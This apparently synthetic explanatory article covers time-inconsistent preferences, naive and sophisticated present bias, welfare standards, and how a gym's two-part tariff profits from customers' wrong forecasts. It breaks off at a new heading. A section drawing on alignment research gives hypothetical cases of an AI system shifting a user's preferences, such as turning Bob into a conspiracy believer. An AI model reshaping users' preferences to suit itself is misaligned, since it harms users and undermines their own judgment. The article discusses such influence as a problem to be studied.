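# Exploiting or protecting people who mispredict how their own preferences will change

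## How preferences shift over time and how people forecast the shift

In economics and decision theory, time inconsistency means ranking the same future options differently as time passes, with no new information. For example, someone decides on Sunday to go to the gym on Thursday evening, but on Thursday she prefers to stay on the sofa, although she has learned nothing new about either option or her health. Economists have studied such reversals since the 1950s, mainly to understand saving, borrowing, addiction and procrastination.

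People differ in whether they foresee the reversal. A sophisticated person forecasts it correctly and plans around it. A naive person expects no reversal, and a partially naive person expects a milder one than she will get. A seller, lender or algorithm that predicts a person's behavior better than she does can protect her from her mistake or exploit it. Exploitation here means gaining from a person's wrong forecast of her own behavior, at a loss to her by some stated standard.

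### A gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) is about how a machine might infer people's preferences from their behavior. In one example, a gym membership costs 1 today, exercising takes 16 in effort one step later, and the exercise brings a benefit of 30 one step after that. The person multiplies the value of anything t steps away by 1/(1+t), a simple case of hyperbolic discounting.

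On the day she signs, buying a membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. Going home without one is worth 0, so the plan looks good. At the gym door, she has already paid the fee and the effort is immediate, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is still worth 0, so she prefers to go home.

The effort is still 16 and the benefit still 30, but their relative weight has changed. At signing, a unit of benefit counts two thirds as much as a unit of effort (1/3 against 1/2), and at the door it counts only half as much. The reversal occurs only if the effort is between 15 and 18. Below 15 she would go through with it, and above 18 she would never have wanted the membership.

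Her choice on signing day depends on how she handles the coming reversal in her preferences. A resolute planner sticks to her initial preferences, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive planner also buys, planning to exercise, but then stays home and loses the 1 she paid. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would stay home and lose 1, so she does not buy. Judged by signing-day preferences, the resolute planner ends at +1, the sophisticated one at 0 and the naive one at −1.

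If the person discounted exponentially, multiplying by the same factor γ for each step of delay, the planners would all behave the same way. On signing day, the value of exercising would be γ times its value at the door, and multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a gain into a loss. Anyone who found the plan worth a fee would therefore carry it out. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that under exponential discounting, the resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are all the same as the ordinary optimal policy.

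### Strotz's problem and his two remedies

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) first showed that only exponential discounting is consistent. Strotz imagined a person with a fixed stock to consume over a period of time, such as a sailor's fresh water. At date τ, she gives consumption at a later date t a weight λ(t − τ), which depends only on how far off t is. Her best plan spreads the stock so that weight times marginal utility (the extra enjoyment from one more unit) is equal at every remaining date. If she reconsiders later, she applies the same rule, but each remaining date is now closer, so its weight may have changed. The old plan remains best only if all the remaining weights have changed in the same proportion, which requires λ to fall at a constant proportional rate, λ(t) = kᵗ. Strotz called this the "harmony case". In his illustration, the relative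 importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

On this account, preferring a particular date does not make a person's choices inconsistent. She may look forward more to champagne on September 26 because it is her birthday, and that enthusiasm need not grow as the day approaches. Weights that depend on how far away the date is can make her choices inconsistent, because that distance keeps shrinking. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, states more exactly that exponential discounting is the only consistent form when the weight depends on delay alone. If the weight can also depend on the calendar date, other forms are consistent provided the weight is the product of one factor for the date of consumption and another for the date of decision.

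A person who fails to notice the conflict keeps abandoning her plans, and Strotz called her a spendthrift. He described two remedies for a person who does notice it. The first is precommitment, in which she removes the later option in advance or attaches a penalty to it. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, forgoing the interest. In the gym example, a penalty of 2 for staying home would be enough. Exercising, at −1, would then beat staying home, at −2, so the sophisticated planner would buy the membership on signing day. The second remedy is consistent planning, in which she leaves her later options open, rules out every plan she knows she would not follow, and picks the best of the rest. The sophisticated planner did this when she declined the membership.

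Strotz was puzzled that people do not precommit more often. He reasoned that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will make sacrifices to keep options open as well as to close them.

Strotz's mathematics of consistent planning turned out to be wrong. He had concluded that the consistent planner acts like an exponential discounter, with a constant rate equal to the rate at which her true weights fall at the present moment. Tyson recounts that Robert Pollak found the analysis defective in 1968, and that a long debate followed about how a person's successive selves play against one another. Strotz's derivation let the planner rearrange consumption only within a very short interval, taking as given the interval's total and all consumption after it. It therefore left out her most important choice, how much to leave to later selves who will divide it as they please.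 Pollak instead let her decide at a finite number of dates, looked for a plan she would actually follow at each of them, and then took the limit as the gaps between dates shrank.

### When naive and sophisticated savers look the same

Pollak's repair produced a surprise. If enjoyment rises with the logarithm of consumption, the naive and the sophisticated saver consume exactly the same amounts.

Under logarithmic utility, a naive saver and a sophisticated one can consume the same amounts. Consider a person who has 12 units to consume over three periods and who, in each period, counts consumption in any later period at half weight. If she is naive, she eats 6 now and plans to eat 3 in each of the next two periods. In the second period, she counts the third at half weight again, so she eats 4 and leaves 2. If she is sophisticated, she knows from the start that she will eat two thirds of whatever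 she has left in the second period. This misallocation lowers her enjoyment by a fixed amount however much she saves, so knowing about it gives her no reason to save more or less, and she also eats 6, then 4, then 2.

A complete record of consumption would show 6, 4, 2 in both cases. The two people differ only in what they would have said if asked, after the first period, what they would consume next.

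In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) extend the comparison from logarithmic utility to a wider family of utility functions with a curvature parameter θ, where θ = 1 gives the logarithm. When plans are inconsistent and at least three periods remain, the sophisticated saver keeps a larger share of her wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if θ is below 1, whatever the pattern of discounting. In the 12-unit example with θ = 2, the naive saver eats 4.97 units in the first period and the sophisticated one eats 4.93. With θ = 0.5, they eat 8.00 and 8.28. Gaps this small would be undetectable in any real data, but Groneck and colleagues find that the gaps can be large for plausible values of θ in a quantitative version of their model. They also show that the rule fails once the person has risky labour income or cannot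 borrow freely. Most people face both, so a household's savings rate is not a reliable guide to its foresight.

By contrast, Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, find further families of preferences, neither logarithmic nor additive across periods, under which naive and sophisticated plans coincide. In these cases a single unchanging utility function would explain all of a consumer's choices, so those choices would reveal neither her inconsistency nor her naivety. She is also safe from a money pump, a sequence of trades each of which she accepts and which together leave her poorer. That protection applies when she buys consumption at market prices, but it does not obviously extend to contracts that charge her if her forecast is wrong. The naive saver with 12 units would agree to a fee on taking more than 3 in the second period, because she expects to take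 3.

### Present bias and the forecast of it

Most later work replaces the hyperbola with a simpler formula. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), took it from Phelps and Pollak, who had devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and from David Laibson, who applied it within a single life. If uₜ is the person's enjoyment in period t, then what she tries to maximise in that period is

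Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary exponential impatience, and β represents present bias. β multiplies the value of everything after the present, so a β below 1 gives the present extra weight. When a person compares two future dates, β multiplies both and cancels, so present bias doesn't affect her ranking. Once the earlier date arrives, β no longer multiplies it, and her ranking can flip.

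The gym example still works under the new formula. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, buying and exercising is worth −1 + ½(−16 + 30) = +6 on signing day, but exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 at the gym door.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, use a second number, β̂, for the β a person expects her future selves to have. She is sophisticated if β̂ = β, naive if β̂ = 1 while β is below 1, and partially naive if β̂ lies in between. A set of lecture notes, *Behavioral Char of Naivete* (2024), compares three rankings of the same options: what she wants in advance, what she will want when the time comes, and what she now thinks she will want then. She is time-inconsistent if the first and second rankings differ, and naive if the second and third differ.

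Partial naivety can do as much harm as complete naivety. In the gym example, a person expects to exercise if 30β̂ exceeds 16, which means β̂ must be above about 0.53. Her true β is 0.5. With β̂ = 0.52 she declines the membership, but with β̂ = 0.55 she buys it and stays home, just as she would if she were completely unaware of her present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a similar result for procrastination. In any given situation, a person must have some minimum degree of naivety to procrastinate severely, but for any degree of naivety, however slight, there are situations in which she will.

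Their paper also explains why more choice can make matters worse. A person chooses which task to plan by its long-run net benefit, but decides whether to do it today by comparing the immediate effort with the small loss from a brief delay. If she is offered a better but more laborious option, she may plan to do that instead and then postpone it indefinitely. An employee who would have enrolled at once in a pension plan with a single fund may never enrol in a plan with many, because she always means to research the funds next week.

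One objection is that people learn. Someone who has skipped the gym forty times should have revised β̂. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that their results hold only if people do not learn fully, and suggest that a person may recognise her weakness in general but still underestimate it in each particular case. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the model, so the theory cannot establish it.

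### Too late and too soon

Foresight does not always help, as O'Donoghue and Rabin showed with a pair of examples in their 1999 paper. A cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next week, a great one the week after and the best one in week 4. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, respectively. Everyone has β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

Suppose first that the person must spend one of these Saturdays writing a report and miss that week's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so the Saturdays differ only in which film she misses. Without present bias, she would write it in week 1 and miss a film worth 3.

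In week 1, the naive person compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which she counts at half weight as 2.5, and decides to wait. In week 2 she compares 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and waits again. In week 3 she compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits again. She writes the report in week 4 and misses the best film. Each time she waited, she expected to write it the following Saturday.

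The sophisticated person reasons backwards. In week 3 she would put off the report, since 8 is more than 6.5. She would therefore write it in week 2, because she would rather give up 5 than miss the best film, which counts as a loss of 6.5. In week 1 she knows she will write the report in week 2, so she waits, since 2.5 is less than 3. This delays the report by only one week.

Partially naive people may finish earlier than the fully naive or just as late, depending on β̂. With β̂ = 0.6, a person correctly foresees that she would shirk in week 3, so she finishes in week 2. With β̂ = 0.7, she wrongly expects not to shirk in week 3, so she finishes in week 4, as the fully naive do.

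Now suppose she has no report to write, but has a coupon for one film and no money for another. The pleasure of seeing a film is immediate. Without present bias, she would save the coupon for week 4. If she is naive, she skips the first two films because their values, 3 and 5, are below the 6.5 she assigns to the week 4 film. In week 3 she uses the coupon, because seeing the great film right away is worth 8 to her.

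The sophisticated person foresees that she would give in. She would therefore take the good film in week 2, because it is worth 5 then, while waiting would get her the great film at half weight, or 4. In week 1, she uses the coupon on the mediocre film, which is worth 3, because waiting would get her the good film at half weight, or 2.5.

| Planner | Report: film missed | Coupon: film seen |
|---|---|---|
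| No present bias (β = 1) | Week 1, worth 3 | Week 4, worth 13 |
| Naive | Week 4, worth 13 | Week 3, worth 8 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2, worth 5 | Week 1, worth 3 |

With the coupon, correct foresight leaves the person much worse off. Even with her impatience in week 1, she would prefer the naive person's outcome, because a film worth 8 in week 3 is worth 4 to her now, and she gets only 3. She lacks only a way to commit herself to waiting. Because she expects to give in later, waiting now seems pointless to her, and this reasoning works backward from the last week to the first.

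Even a small bias can do large damage. O'Donoghue and Rabin measure the loss with present bias removed, in a setting where no cost or reward exceeds X. When the cost is immediate, the sophisticated person never loses more than X(1 − β)/β, which is about 5% of X when β is 0.95. The naive person's loss can approach 2X over enough periods, because each postponement adds a little. When the reward is immediate, the two bounds are swapped.

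Foresight can also make people with present bias look unusually patient. In another of their examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss a different televised match depending on the day she chooses. Without present bias, she would choose Saturday. The sophisticated student knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday, earlier than someone with no self-control problem would.

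O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that sophistication helps more often than it hurts, including in addiction, but they use the coupon case to show that this isn't always true. When people have a single task to complete, their choices can reveal whether they are naive or sophisticated, which a record of their consumption may not. The economist David Freeman shows that an extra opportunity to do the task can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier, even if neither uses that opportunity.

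### Other ways to misjudge one's future tastes

Someone who pays for a gym membership and doesn't use it may have made any of several mistakes, or none. Strotz's planner drops yesterday's plan because the same discount function now starts from a later date, "not because his tastes have changed in any unexpected way" or because he knows more. A person who is naive in this sense knows how tiring exercise is and how good it is for her, but she is wrong about how much weight she will give the tiredness.

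People with projection bias expect their future tastes to resemble today's more than they will. Hungry shoppers, for example, buy too much food because they overestimate how hungry they will be next week. This error can occur without present bias. Suppose a gym customer discounts exponentially, halving the value of costs and benefits with each period of delay. Membership has a fee of 1, and the benefit of exercising is worth 15 at the time of the visit. The effort feels like 8 when she is rested and 16 when she is tired. She signs up on a Saturday morning, when she is rested, and expects an effort of 12, halfway between the two. The membership then seems worth −1 + ½(−12 + 15) = +0.5, so she buys it. When she arrives tired after work, the effort of 16 exceeds the benefit of 15, and she goes home. If she had forecast an effort of 16, she would not have bought the membership.

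She has no present bias and expects none (β = β̂ = 1), yet she has still mispredicted how her preferences would change. The direction of her error depends on her state when she makes the forecast. If she predicted on a tired evening how a visit would feel on a Saturday when she was rested, she would overestimate the effort and might turn down a membership she would have used. Naive present bias produces a more regular error, because it would lead her to overestimate her future patience whatever her mood on the day she signs.

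In habit formation, a person's own behaviour changes her tastes. Smoking this year, for example, makes her want to smoke next year. This involves no forecasting error if she foresees the change. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addicts who know that consuming more today will leave them worse off and wanting more tomorrow, and who take this into account. Strotz's proof that exponential discounters are consistent also allows enjoyment to depend on past consumption. A person makes an error when she does not foresee the habit, for example if she starts smoking at parties and expects to want cigarettes only there. Projection bias is often the reason, because she imagines next year's craving with the tastes of a non-smoker. Unforeseen habits differ from other mispredicted changes because another party can create them. A seller may do so by offering a free trial, for instance.

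Learning is also different from a change in preferences. A gym member who stops going because her knee turns out to be bad, or because the pool is always closed, has learned something new, but her preferences are the same. If she signed up knowing that one gym in five disappoints, she made no mistake and was just unlucky. The case is harder if she discovers that she dislikes exercise. She already had that taste, so she did not mispredict a *change* in preference. Yet if people regularly expect to enjoy new things more than they do, a seller can profit from that error much as it can from mispredicted changes.

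Naive and partially naive present bias, projection bias, and unforeseen habit formation all count as mispredicting one's own preference change. Sophisticated present bias does not, because the person forecasts the shift correctly even when she cannot prevent it. A foreseen habit or a change of mind on new evidence does not count either. Of the errors that count, β and β̂ describe only present bias. An outsider who wanted to exploit or correct projection bias or unforeseen habit formation would need to know something about the particular taste, such as how tired the person will be on Thursday or how quickly smoking becomes a habit.

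## By what standard a naive person is made worse off

As defined earlier, exploitation requires that a person wrongly predicts her own preferences or behavior, that the other party gains because of that error, and that she loses by a stated standard. Someone who buys running shoes for a marathon and then only walks the dog in them has mispredicted her behavior, but the shop has not profited from her mistake if she would have bought them to walk the dog anyway. Someone with β = 1/2 who borrows 10 to spend today, knowing that she will repay 18 next month, may have taken a bad loan, but the lender has not exploited her in this sense because she made no forecasting error. The definition does not require intent, so a gym can exploit its members even if its owner has never thought about self-control.

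The gym's customer expected to exercise but stayed home, and she would have kept her money if she had foreseen this. It is harder to say whether paying made her worse off, because she ranks the outcomes differently on different days. The table shows how she values them with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, if we treat her at each date as a separate self who ignores the past.

| Outcome | Signing day | At the gym door | One step later | Long-run standard |
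|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys and exercises | +6 | −1 | +30 | +13 |
| Buys and stays home | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

### The long-run standard

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that economists who use the β–δ formula for policy mostly judge welfare in one of two ways. They either apply the long-run standard, setting β to 1 and adding up the results, or look for agreement among the person's successive selves.

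The naive buyer ends up 14 below her plan by the long-run standard, but only 1 below where she would have been with no sale. The loss of 1 is what matters for a charge of exploitation, because she would not have exercised without a membership either, so the gym did not cause the other 13 of the shortfall.

The long-run standard ranks every pair of outcomes, and it matches what the person herself wants when all the consequences are still in the future. The main objection is that it gives the self who plans authority over the self who acts. One can argue that the planner sees more clearly because immediate rewards and costs do not sway her, but also, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and over-intellectualize it from a distance. Her choices cannot settle this, and neither can asking her which of them to respect, because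 she would have to answer in advance, as the planner.

Deferring to the earlier self can look much worse when the problem isn't present bias. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

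### Agreement among her selves

By the Pareto standard, one outcome is better than another if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other. The gym sale is worse than no sale by this standard, because the signing-day self loses 1 and the later selves gain nothing. We can conclude this without deciding which self is right.

The signing-day self agreed to pay and then exercise, which she valued at +6. Instead she paid and stayed home, because the self at the gym door would not exercise. The signing-day self would have refused that outcome if offered it in those terms. A defender of the gym could reply that she signed sincerely, but her signature does not show agreement among her selves, because it rested on a false forecast of what another self would do.

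On many other questions the Pareto standard gives no ranking. Once she has the membership, the signing-day self wants her to exercise and the self at the door does not, so the standard does not settle whether a fine for skipping would be good for her. It also cannot rank the loan of 10 against no loan, because today's self gains 10 − 9 = 1 while next month's self loses 18. By the long-run standard, the loan leaves her 8 worse off.

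Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, object that treating each decision point as a separate agent often leaves welfare ambiguous. Suppose a consumer can keep her savings in an open account, which she can spend from at any time, or a locked one, which releases the money only later, and she picks the locked account. On the usual reading, this helps today's self and hurts tomorrow's. Gul and Pesendorfer propose that she has the same ranking in every period. She ranks the locked account first, the open account with a spending spree second, and the open account with the effort of resisting one last. She is better off at every date for having locked the money away. Both readings fit her behavior equally well, so the conclusion that she is better off at every date depends on an assumption that temptation itself makes her worse off.

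Compensation can sometimes bring the present and future selves into agreement too. Rasmusen (2012) considers a person who cannot borrow against her future income, and shows that suppressing a vice while transferring money from her future self to her present self can benefit both. Suppose the vice brings a pleasure of 6 now and a harm of 10 later. With β = 1/2, it is worth 6 − 5 = +1 to the present self, so she would object to a ban. If the ban comes with a transfer of 3 from the future self, the present self gains −1 + 3 − 1.5 = +0.5, and the future self gains 10 − 3 = 7. Rasmusen's argument does not depend on present bias, but someone must arrange the transfer.

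The Pareto standard can also be too lenient. Economists usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. Bernheim and Rangel observe that, under this assumption, leaving all consumption to the last period is always Pareto optimal, even for someone with no present bias. If the saver with 12 units starves for two periods and eats everything in the third, no change could help her earlier selves without taking food from the last one.

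### What she would never choose

Bernheim and Rangel judge whether a person is better off by her choices, without claiming to know what she truly wants. An outcome x is unambiguously better than y if she never chooses y when x is available. If her choices between x and y conflict, their standard does not rank them.

The naive gym buyer could have gone without a membership, so by signing up and then going home she in effect chose to pay for nothing. If we take that choice at face value, this rule can't rank no sale above the sale. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices in which the person misunderstood her options, including by mispredicting the consequences. If we set aside the signing and ask her directly whether she wants to pay 1 for nothing, she declines, which makes no sale unambiguously better than the sale.

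This makes the verdict depend on evidence that her forecast was wrong. Bernheim and Rangel would accept her own admission, a test of what she understood, or findings from neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that drug-associated cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made around those cues are a poor guide to welfare.

The rule is cautious even for people who forecast perfectly. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, for a person with present bias, one consumption plan is unambiguously better than another only if it is worth more with β applied again for every period of delay than the other is worth with β applied once. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, a reward two periods away must be more than four times as large as an immediate one to be unambiguously better. If the person could commit today, she would wait for any reward more than twice as large.

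The handicap grows quickly with delay. If a period is a day and β is 0.95, a reward thirty days away is weighted by 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule may therefore be useful for short-term procrastination but of little use for retirement.

They also offer a way to sharpen it, which partly defends the long-run standard. Suppose we keep only the choices in which a person settles her whole plan at once, and discard those she makes in stages, because a staged decision does not reflect a single point of view. For an ordinary budget, the best plans are then exactly those the first self would choose. If the first period is short, nearly everything lies in the future, so the first self's ranking is close to the long-run one.

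But the first self's preferences are the standard partly because hers is the only known ranking of whole lives. Her later selves cannot choose what she consumed in the past, so nobody knows how they would rank it. That seems a weak reason to let the first self overrule the others.

### Correct beliefs, unchanged preferences

A person can misjudge her future patience without being inconsistent. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models a borrower whose discount factor varies at random between periods. She plans for each possible value and carries out the plan, so she never disagrees with her earlier self about what to do when she is impatient. But she overestimates how often she will be patient. In the simplest version of the model, she is impatient in every period.

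Chatterjee and Garrett keep the naive person's preferences unchanged and judge the outcome using correct beliefs about how often she will be patient. They assume the lenders' beliefs are correct, reasoning that a firm sees many similar customers while each customer knows only herself.

Suppose the gym customer is such a person, with a discount factor of 1/2 on impatient days and 0.9 on patient ones. At the door, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = +11 if she is patient and −1 if she is not. She signs up on an impatient day because she believes there is a one in five chance that she will be patient when it is time to exercise, which makes the membership seem worth −1 + ½ × 0.2 × 11 = +0.1. If she is actually always impatient, the sale costs her 1, as before. But she was right to stay home, and she would have agreed when she signed up. By the long-run standard, both buying the membership and skipping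 the workout were mistakes.

In credit markets, the choice between these standards determines whether naive borrowers appear to consume too early or too late. In an earlier model that assumes present bias, the economists Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi use the long-run standard and conclude that naive borrowers borrow too much and repay too late, which means they consume too early. Chatterjee and Garrett derive similar contracts but find that consumption comes too late.

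The reversal is easiest to see without a lender. The naive saver with logarithmic utility described earlier plans to eat 6, 3 and 3 but actually eats 6, 4 and 2. By the long-run standard she should have eaten 4 in each period, so she ate too early. She would also eat 6, 4 and 2 if she were time-consistent, with a discount factor of 1/2 in every period, but wrongly expected in period 1 that it would rise to 1 in the next. In that case, with correct beliefs she would have given the three periods weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and eaten about 6.86, 3.43 and 1.71. By that standard she ate too late, because she saved in the expectation of becoming more patient than she did. Lenders in Chatterjee and Garrett's model likewise design contracts for the more patient person the customer expects to become.

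The two accounts can fit the same behavior, but a regulator would delay consumption under one and bring it forward under the other. Chatterjee and Garrett also show that consumption can come too late even when the borrower's beliefs are correct. In that case a regulator cannot help her, because she already gets the best expected outcome possible when lenders must break even and cannot observe her patience.

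### Every self she could become

So far the person's preferences have changed on their own, but a seller or an AI assistant may also change them. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning, has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a score for each step. The dynamic version has a separate set of scores for each state of mind the person might be in, and the machine's actions can change her state of mind as well as her situation. Each set includes a score for every step, even steps she would take in a different state of mind.

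Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but would rate it at +100 as a believer. No policy is best by both sets of scores, a situation they call "normatively ambiguous".

They propose a test called unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every state of mind that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

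EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here θ is a state of mind, π is the policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. Doing nothing always passes, so Carroll and colleagues add that the machine should choose a Pareto-efficient policy among those that pass. A passing policy is Pareto-efficient if no other passing policy scores at least as high according to every state of mind and higher according to at least one.

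Under this test, Bob as a believer can veto a policy, but his approval is not enough to justify converting him. A system that simply adds up his approval from moment to moment lacks this protection, because converting him could raise the total.

The gym sale fails the test because the signing-day self rates paying and staying home at −1. But the scores must apply to what actually happens. A system that learned the scores by asking her on signing day how she liked the offer would mistake her optimism for a preference. Carroll and colleagues mention that one could score each step by correct beliefs instead, but warn that separating beliefs from preferences is very difficult.

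In their most troubling example, Diana is tired and on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired and +100 once energized, the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores can separate the two cases. Under unambiguous desirability, both systems do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

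### The fast-food order

In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. Suppose β = 1/2 and the meal gives her a pleasure of 10 at once but harms her health by 16 later. The meal is worth ½(10 − 16) = −3 to her in advance, but 10 − 8 = +2 at dinnertime.

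Alice is not naive on this point, because she foresaw the request and so asked the assistant to refuse it. An assistant that places the order may harm her, but it does not exploit a wrong forecast.

Under the long-run standard, the meal leaves Alice 6 worse off, so the assistant should refuse. The Pareto standard doesn't settle the question, because the earlier Alice wants a refusal and the later Alice wants dinner. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't settle it either, unless there is evidence that she misunderstood something on one of the two occasions. Hunger would not count as a misunderstanding, because Bernheim and Rangel treat eating a burger when hungry as a different experience from eating one when full. It would matter, though, if she gave the first instruction without considering how hungry she might get.

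Correcting Alice's beliefs does not help if she knew all the facts both when she asked for the refusal and when she ordered the burger. A time-consistent person of the kind Chatterjee and Garrett describe would want the order filled, because she would have agreed in advance that she should have the burger on an impatient evening. But that person would have had no reason to ask for a refusal. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, Alice is best off if she cannot order at all, and worst off if she can order and has to resist. A reliable refusal would then help her, but an assistant that argues and might give in would leave her tempted.

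Suppose the assistant can only place the order or not, and Alice has no other way to get the food. Unambiguous desirability then allows the assistant only to do nothing, because the earlier Alice rates the meal at −3, below the 0 she gets from no order. Soothing her health worries until she no longer minded would not change this, because her original state of mind would still count.

Now suppose that without the assistant Alice would order the burger herself. Blocking the order would make the dinnertime Alice worse off by 2, so it fails the test. Again only doing nothing passes, but this time she eats the burger. The result depends on what counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to determine in practice.

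Adding an option can break the deadlock. In the case where Alice has no other way to order, the assistant might also be able to offer a plain meal with a pleasure of 1 and no harm to her health. The earlier Alice values it at +0.5 and the later one at +1, so it passes, although at dinnertime she would still prefer the burger. When only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all. That seems the wrong lesson for Alice, because without an assistant nobody would give her the refusal she asked for.

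## How a contract profits from a wrong self-forecast

The gym's prices so far, a fee of 1 and nothing per visit, were arbitrary. A gym that predicts its customers' behavior better than they do can take their errors into account when it sets prices. *Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) works out which prices would earn such a gym the most. It distinguishes investment goods, such as exercise, where the burden comes now and the benefit later, from leisure goods, such as borrowing to spend, where the order is reversed. The seller charges a two-part tariff, made up of a fixed fee L and a price p for each use.

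### The best price for a gym visit

On signing day, the gym offers a membership fee L and a price per visit p. One period later, a member pays L, learns how much effort a visit would take, and decides whether to go. If she goes, she exerts effort c and pays p immediately, and receives a benefit b one period later. Each visit costs the gym an amount a. The effort varies at random. F(x) is the probability that it is below x, and f is its density. Not joining is worth 0 to her, and we can set δ = 1.

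She pays nothing on the day she signs, so β cancels out. She therefore values any given pattern of visits by the long-run standard, and she is wrong only about how often she will go.

When the day comes, she goes if c is below βb − p. On signing day she expects to go if c is below β̂b − p. The most she will pay for membership is the total value of the visits she expects to make:

L = ∫ (b − p − c) f(c) dc, taken over all c below β̂b − p

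A gym without rivals charges exactly that. Its profit per member is the fee plus whatever it gains or loses on the visits she really makes:

Π = L + (p − a) × F(βb − p)

Her forecast β̂ determines what she pays, and her true β determines what the gym has to provide. Setting the derivative of Π with respect to p to zero gives the best price:

a − p = (1 − β̂)b × f(β̂b − p)/f(βb − p) + [F(β̂b − p) − F(βb − p)]/f(βb − p)

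The left side is the discount below cost on each visit. The first term on the right is the part of the discount that serves as commitment, and it is zero for a fully naive customer (β̂ = 1), who sees no need for help getting to the gym. The second term is the part that exploits overestimated use. It is zero for a sophisticated customer (β̂ = β), who expects exactly as many visits as she will make.

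Suppose effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with b = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a = 0.3. The density is then 1 everywhere, so the formula reduces to a − p = (1 − β̂)b + (β̂ − β)b = (1 − β)b = 0.3. The best price per visit is therefore 0, whatever the customer's β̂.

The gym reaches this price for different reasons. If it charged a sophisticated customer its cost of 0.3, she would never come, because the benefit counts as only 0.3 when she decides whether to go, and the price would cancel it. Each 0.01 cut in the price brings her in on one more day in a hundred. On that extra day, the effort and the price add up to 0.3 and the benefit is 0.6, so on signing day she values the visit at 0.3. She will pay a higher fee in return for a visit price low enough to get her to come, so the gym keeps cutting that price until its loss on a visit is also 0.3.

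A naive customer thinks she needs no such encouragement. But at any price from 0 to 0.3, she overestimates her visits by 30 in a hundred, so when the gym cuts the price by 0.01, she expects to save 0.003 more than she will. The gym can add that 0.003 to her fee. However, the lower price also brings one extra visit in a hundred, on which the gym loses a − p. Cutting the price further stops being profitable when a − p reaches 0.3.

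| Customer | Price per visit | Visits expected | Visits made | Fee | Profit | Her net gain (long-run standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias (β = 1) | 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Sophisticated (β̂ = 0.5) | 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.135 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Partially naive (β̂ = 0.75) | 0 | 45% | 30% | 0.169 | 0.079 | −0.034 |
| Naive (β̂ = 1) | 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.045 |

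The sophisticated customer pays 0.135, which is what her visits are worth by the long-run standard. She goes as often as someone without present bias and pays the same in total. DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude more generally that time inconsistency makes customers worse off only if they are naive.

The fully naive customer makes the same visits but pays 0.18 for them. The gym's profit doubles from 0.045 to 0.09, and she loses the 0.045 that the gym gains. If the gym taught her to forecast correctly before she signed, it would lose half its profit.

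A partial lesson that moves β̂ from 1 to 0.75 would remove half of her error but only a quarter of her loss, saving her 0.011. The first imaginary visits a person adds to her forecast are on days of moderate effort, when going would be well worth it, so she pays a lot for them. The last ones she adds are on days when going would barely be worthwhile even by the long-run standard, so dropping them hardly lowers the fee.

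A free visit is thus not evidence of exploitation. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) point out in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* that DellaVigna and Malmendier's per-use discount helps a sophisticated customer commit herself and also lets the firm exploit a naive one. Someone who saw only the price list could not tell which kind of customer the gym had in mind. They would have to compare how many visits people expect to make with how many they actually make.

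### Underuse and overuse

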